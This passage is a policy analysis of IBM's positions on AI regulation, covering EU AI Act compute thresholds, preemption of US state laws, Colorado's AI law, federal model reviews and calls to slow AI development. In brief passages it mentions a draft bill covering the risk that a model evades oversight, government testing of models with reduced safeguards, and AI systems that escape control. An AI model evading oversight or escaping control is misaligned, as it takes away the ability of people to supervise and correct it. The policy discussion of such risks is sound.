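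In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission added a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* gives IBM's own Granite as an example of a general-purpose model. A rough calculation shows where one of these models falls. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the text through the model and four to work out the corrections. IBM released Granite 3.0 8B in October 2024, with about 8 billion parameters, after training it on about 12 trillion tokens:

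6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations

That is almost six times the guideline for a general-purpose model and about one-seventeenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model would still fall between the two if the estimate were off by a factor of two in either direction. A larger model, Granite 4.0 H-Small from October 2025, uses about 9 billion of its 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold. By the same formula, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and over 15 trillion training tokens, is at nearly four times the threshold.

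Because IBM publishes both Granite models under an open licence, the Act requires only a copyright policy and a summary of training content for them. IBM has until August 2027 to comply for Granite 3.0, because that model was on the market before the duties began in August 2025. If IBM sold a closed model of the same size, it would also have to provide the documentation.

Montgomery asked Congress in May 2023 to require technical disclosure from developers. The EU's four basic duties are the closest equivalent in European law, but the exemption for open models relieves IBM of the two that cover technical documentation. A bank that builds on Granite can inspect the weights, but these provisions give it no right to the documentation a closed developer would have to provide, so the bank depends on what IBM chooses to publish.

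The guidelines also affect IBM's clients. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Granite 3.0 8B that would be about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, far more than a typical client would use to adapt a model to its own data. In most cases, IBM therefore remains the model's only provider, while the client is responsible for any high-risk use it makes of the model. This is fairly close to the division of responsibility IBM wanted. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and IBM can be any of the four depending on the contract.

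The Act also created a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Montgomery had told Senator Graham that the United States did not need an agency to regulate AI, but IBM is now subject to one in Europe.

### The code of practice

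IBM signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) named it among the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists it. The list does not include Meta, which founded the AI Alliance with IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Commission records no such limit for IBM.

The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding. A developer that signs the code signals its intent to follow it, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether it does, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign has to prove its compliance another way.

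The copyright chapter matters most of the three for IBM's open models. It commits signatories to respect the signals websites use to refuse automated collection, to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting models, but does not cover open models that are exempt under the Act. The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, so it would start to matter for IBM if the company trained a model with about eight times the computing power used for Granite 4.0 H-Small.

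Signing therefore required little of IBM and is weak evidence that the company had come to support model-level rules. It does show that IBM preferred working within the European rules to resisting them publicly, while it was asking Washington to regulate only the uses of AI.

### Delay and simplification

By 2025 many companies were asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, suggested that the Commission consider a pause. A Commission official replied that a general moratorium was "not on the table", as Euronews (2025) reported in September.

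Two months later the Commission proposed a partial delay, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, because the authorities and technical standards were not ready. The Act works much like European product-safety law, in that a company can show that it complies by following a recognised standard. Jochen Friedrich of IBM had explained the Act to companies in these terms in a presentation, *EU AI Act* (Friedrich, 2025), and called standards and tools the key to compliance. Without the standards, a firm selling a hiring tool would have had to work out for itself what counts as adequate data or oversight.

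In 2021 IBM wrote that it would take more than 24 months to train staff at the bodies that check high-risk systems and to get the standards written. It is unclear whether IBM lobbied for the delay in 2025 and 2026, but the reasons given for it were largely those IBM had raised in 2021. DIGITALEUROPE lobbied openly. In February 2026 it called the postponement urgent and asked the EU to handle it separately, to leave time for a deeper reform (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026).

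The EU granted the postponement but not the deeper reform. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, along with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of people. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties for most listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the last of the high-risk rules apply from August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The disclosure duties took effect in August 2026. Raposo, a critic of the demands on high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

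The outcome fits poorly with precision regulation. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which are the core of IBM's idea, and kept its rules for models on schedule. At the end of 2026, a developer of a large general-purpose model is under supervision in Europe, but the Act's main duties will not apply for another year to a company selling software that ranks job applicants.

### Krishna's remark of November 2026

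In an interview with the news agency IANS in New Delhi on 16 November 2026, Krishna praised the Indian government for being careful not to over-regulate. Where governments over-regulate, he said, "as we've seen in Europe", there is "no ecosystem at all". Asked about regulating AI, he said Europe was the only place where governments "regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard" (IANS, *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026).

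Krishna did not name the AI Act. His first remark could easily refer to European regulation in general, including the privacy and data rules that technology companies have long complained about. His second complaint about Europe probably included the Act, because he was answering a question about AI and the Act is Europe's main law on the subject.

The claim that Europe has "no ecosystem at all" is an exaggeration. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs both signed the code of practice, as IBM did, and Mistral had joined IBM in the open-weights letter that July. The duties for high-risk uses could not have done much of the damage by themselves, because most had not yet taken effect, though companies may well have held back in anticipation.

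Krishna's remarks do not contradict what Montgomery said in 2023. She praised the idea behind the Act, and someone can agree that the law should regulate uses of AI but think that the EU regulates too many uses, regulates them too heavily, or should have left models alone. The Indian approach he preferred also partly resembles what she asked of Congress, since India's guidelines recommend looking for gaps in existing laws.

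In March 2024, IBM predicted that the finished Act, including its rules for AI models, would promote innovation and competitiveness. Krishna did not say which European rules he would repeal, but if he had the Act in mind, he was saying that the opposite had happened. IBM might have changed its mind after two years of experience, or Krishna might have been speaking loosely to an Indian audience whose government he wanted to compliment.

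## State laws, federal preemption and model reviews in the US, 2023 to 2026

Federal preemption was sixth of the seven requests that Montgomery sent the Senate in June 2023. By February 2025 it was IBM's main request on AI regulation in Washington. In the submission to the White House that Montgomery signed on February 28, IBM asked the Trump administration to make a federal bill overriding state AI laws "a near-term priority". IBM complained of a "deluge" of state bills, many of them well-intentioned but "poised to wreak havoc on America's domestic AI industry" because their definitions differed and their obligations conflicted. Some could take effect as early as 2026.

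IBM's request had also become broader. In 2023 it wanted federal law to displace state laws "addressing similar concerns", which implies a federal rule on the same subject. In 2025 it wanted a bill whose purpose was preemption, one that "preempts state AI legislation" and "could also include reasonable guardrails" where existing law leaves gaps.

### Preemption with and without federal duties

Suppose a landlord in Denver screens tenants with software, and Colorado requires an impact assessment. Congress could pass a law that requires such assessments nationwide and overrides state laws on the subject. The landlord would then follow the federal rule instead of Colorado's, and a landlord in Texas would have to follow it too. Congress could instead pass a moratorium, which bars states from enforcing their AI laws and puts nothing in their place. The landlord would then not have to do an assessment,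 though older laws against housing discrimination would still apply.

Some proposals fall in between. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while lawmakers worked out a lasting national framework. In January, BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, suggested that a federal law should override only state laws "addressing the same issue". This is close to what IBM asked for in 2023. IBM's 2025 wording could fit either proposal.

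### The duties in 2023 and 2025

The regulatory part of the 2025 letter restates the central idea of Montgomery's testimony, but the duties attached to it had changed.

| Subject | Testimony, May 2023 | Letter, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Required by law | Voluntary, with bias testing and openness about the tests |
| Third-party audits | No request | Congress should not require them |
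| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required for certain uses | Still a requirement |
| Technical disclosure by developers | How they built the model, how it performs, what data they used | The training datasets |
| Defining high-risk uses | Yes | Yes, and prohibited uses as well |
| Ethics official and ethics board | Companies must have them "or be required to" | No mention |

The important change is in the first row, where the letter replaced a legal requirement with "Voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)". Making the assessments voluntary reversed Montgomery's position, but opposing mandatory audits did not, since she had never asked for them. A law can require a company to test its own system without requiring an outside auditor, though the bracketed phrase makes the choice look like one between self-testing and outside inspection.

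If the assessment is voluntary, a legislature can still list high-risk uses, but listing a use has much less effect. IBM did allow for "narrow and targeted action" on gaps such as transparency and documentation.

IBM's position on disclosure changed less. It still wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, and it still wanted requirements covering training data, although in its recommendations it wrote of "incentivizing" good practice with data. IBM sent the letter to an administration that had just repealed many of President Biden's AI rules, and in it praised "a permissive regulatory regime", so it may have been asking for what it thought it could get. But it could have left the assessments out instead of calling them voluntary.

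### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that came close to what Montgomery had described. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and a few other matters. A company using such a system had to manage its risks, complete an impact assessment every year and tell people about the system. Anyone the company turned down was entitled to the reasons and a chance to appeal. Developers had to give the companies using their systems the information they needed for their assessments. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it.

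IBM's June 2023 list included high-risk uses, impact assessments, disclosure and enforcement by a public authority. Colorado's law went further in some respects, giving a right of appeal and requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination. It was also a state law, whereas IBM wanted a federal one.

IBM's position on the Colorado law itself is unclear. The regulatory part of the 2025 letter does not name the law, though its warning about rules taking effect in 2026 fits Colorado's, which were then due to start that February. In the letter, IBM proposed defining a consequential decision as one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect on the provision or denial" of certain things to a consumer. Colorado's statute uses the same words. Other state bills used them too, so IBM may not have taken them from Colorado, but it evidently accepted this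 way of identifying high-risk uses. It objected to having many such laws, and it no longer wanted the compulsory assessment that Colorado attached to those uses.

Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI law to 30 June 2026. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in federal court on 9 April 2026 to block enforcement. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement entirely. Legislators then advanced a narrower bill to replace the law, and in late June Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it.

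Colorado's law provides no evidence on whether IBM was right about state laws, because the court stopped enforcement before the law's duties began. Nobody could measure what a compulsory impact assessment costs a company or how much discrimination it detects.

### The moratorium and the bills of 2026

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had tried to stop laws like Colorado's through Congress. His provision in the 2025 budget bill would have set up a programme under which states taking new federal money for AI infrastructure had to accept a moratorium on enforcing their AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quoted the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in favour of the programme. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

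Krishna regretted the defeat. In *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), an interview Axios published on 31 October, he said that IBM had long advocated federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" the effort "got stomped on". Cruz's provision, however, would have stopped the states from enforcing rules without creating any federal ones. When Axios then asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose, Krishna named none and pointed to existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance, which he thought would catch anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse AI".

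Krishna's answer goes beyond the letter Montgomery had signed eight months earlier, which still listed disclosure requirements. An edited interview is weaker evidence of company policy than a formal submission, and Krishna may not have been trying to give a complete answer. But he was asked directly, and IBM already had a list ready in 2023.

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Because an executive order cannot override state law by itself, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force later joined the Colorado case. The order also directed White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House released on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. IBM's view of the December order is unclear. The company's June 2026 statement applauding an executive order on AI refers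 to a later order, on cybersecurity.

The March framework urged Congress to replace state AI rules with uniform federal ones and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. IBM had asked for both in 2023. The framework would also shield AI developers from lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with Krishna's September 2023 principle that AI's creators should be "accountable, not immune to liability".

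The most detailed proposal came from two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published on 4 June 2026, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use or deployment of AI would stand. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists what the draft would require of large frontier developers, meaning those with gross revenue above $500 million a year:

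- They would publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage.
- They would explain how they protect unreleased model weights and respond to safety incidents.
- They would cover risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it evades oversight.

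Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, notes that the draft also requires third-party audits.

The federal draft is almost the reverse of precision regulation, because it places new federal duties on models and leaves states their power over uses. Colorado could still require impact assessments from landlords and employers, so the draft would do little to resolve conflicts between state rules for high-risk uses. It would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, although IBM itself wanted training-data disclosure in federal law. The audits conflict with IBM's 2025 letter, but they would probably not apply to IBM, because its Granite models are small compared with frontier models, even though its revenue is far above $500 million.

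The trade association BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" on the day it appeared and described it as a basis for further bipartisan work. IBM's own view of the draft is unclear.

In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter House bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported for NPR that by mid-September legislators were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick path to a law.

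### The case against preemption without duties

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Obernolte–Trahan draft turns the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states have acted on technology over two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The bill they criticized does contain federal duties, so their argument applies with more force to a moratorium, which fails Steinhauser's standard whenever it displaces a state law that protects anyone.

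Companies that face several different state laws have a reason to help Congress write one federal law. A moratorium on state laws would also remove much of that reason, and companies could then wait indefinitely. Supporters of a temporary moratorium would answer that Congress needs the time. An expiry date does help, provided Congress doesn't keep extending it.

IBM has two replies. The first is that when state laws conflict, a company operating nationally has to comply with all of them at once, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) disputes this, arguing that the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. Its examples include California's and Illinois's laws on AI developers. A company can often meet several similar laws with one set of documents. IBM's worry is more plausible for laws on hiring or lending, where each state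 may define a covered decision differently. But this patchwork of state laws is a reason to adopt a single national rule, which a moratorium would not provide.

The second reply is Krishna's, that existing law already punishes misuse. This works for fraud but less well for the high-risk uses at the centre of precision regulation, because an employer whose software marks down older applicants usually hasn't set out to misuse anything. Discrimination law may still apply, as Montgomery told the Senate, but somebody has to notice the discrimination first, and a rejected applicant learns only that they were rejected. In an interview with Covato (2026), *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, was asked which present risks people underestimate. She began with discrimination in employment, credit and health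 care, which is often hard to detect. IBM originally proposed impact assessments to address this problem, and neither reply replaces them.

### Government review of models

Krishna has been more open to federal involvement where national security is concerned. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said the government's security review of new AI models "serves everybody very well" if officials reach their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in the AI race.

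PYMNTS dates the interview to 5 May 2026. That day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These are very probably the reviews he had in mind, since Fox Business mentioned scrutiny of models from Google and Microsoft. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before deployment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

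On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order followed alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. It also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. IBM applauded the order in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (Krishna, 2026) and linked it to the company's own efforts to secure open-source software.

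At a conference in New York the next day, Krishna backed the order, according to the headline of Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). He wanted light guardrails that let the government "come and intercede" when it has some evidence that "something may be too dangerous", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*. In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, he calls the scheme "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because the government could refuse to buy from a company that stayed out.

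This is a limited departure from regulating use alone. The reviewers examine what a model can do before anyone has put it to a particular use, so the review is model-level regulation in all but legal form. IBM could say that a voluntary scheme isn't regulation, but Krishna himself largely undermined that defence. A better defence is that he treats the regulation of use and model reviews as separate subjects. In the Fox interview he praised banking, health and telecoms regulators for governing the use case, and he discussed model reviews only in connection with security. The 2025 letter had also allowed for new approaches to foundation models at some point, and Mythos could reasonably be that point.

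He has not accepted licensing. Under his version, the developer can go ahead unless the government has evidence of danger and steps in. How much this differs from licensing in practice depends on what "intercede" means. It would be close to a licence for the most capable models if officials could block a release, but very different if they could only warn the developer and start patching software.

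A short review before release also suits open-weight models better than most controls do, because it takes place while the developer can still hold the weights back. It places little burden on IBM, since the order is aimed at frontier models, and IBM benefits if the software it maintains gets patched sooner. The director of the National Security Agency leads the choice of which models qualify and which "trusted partners" get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it is fighting with. Krishna did not address this concern in these remarks, and his point about federal purchasing makes it more serious.

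### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI. Trump replied that slowing down would favour China. Asked about the debate in the October interview with Covato, Rossi said that safety and competitiveness do not conflict. She said rival governments could still agree on technical standards, test methods and safety practices, because no country wants systems that escape control or are used for large-scale cyberattacks.

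Rossi was blunter at an event in Rome in November. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said, according to Pulcini's (2026) Italian report for the news agency Adnkronos, *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*. In the longer text in Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026), she objects that slowing new capabilities treats them as separate from the governance of the technology, and says she wants the two developed together.

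IBM has opposed a pause since 2023, but its emphasis has changed. Montgomery mainly argued that a pause was unnecessary, and only doubted in passing that one was practical. In November, Rossi objected that a slowdown can't be done.

"Impossible" is too strong, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and some of them were proposing to slow down. The main difficulty is getting Chinese developers to do the same, but Rossi herself had told Covato in October that dialogue with China was complex but "not impossible". If the two countries can agree on how to test for systems that escape control, they could also agree to hold back a model that fails. Her preference for building governance into development also supports waiting, because if a developer goes ahead before a new model's safeguards are ready, governance has fallen behind again.
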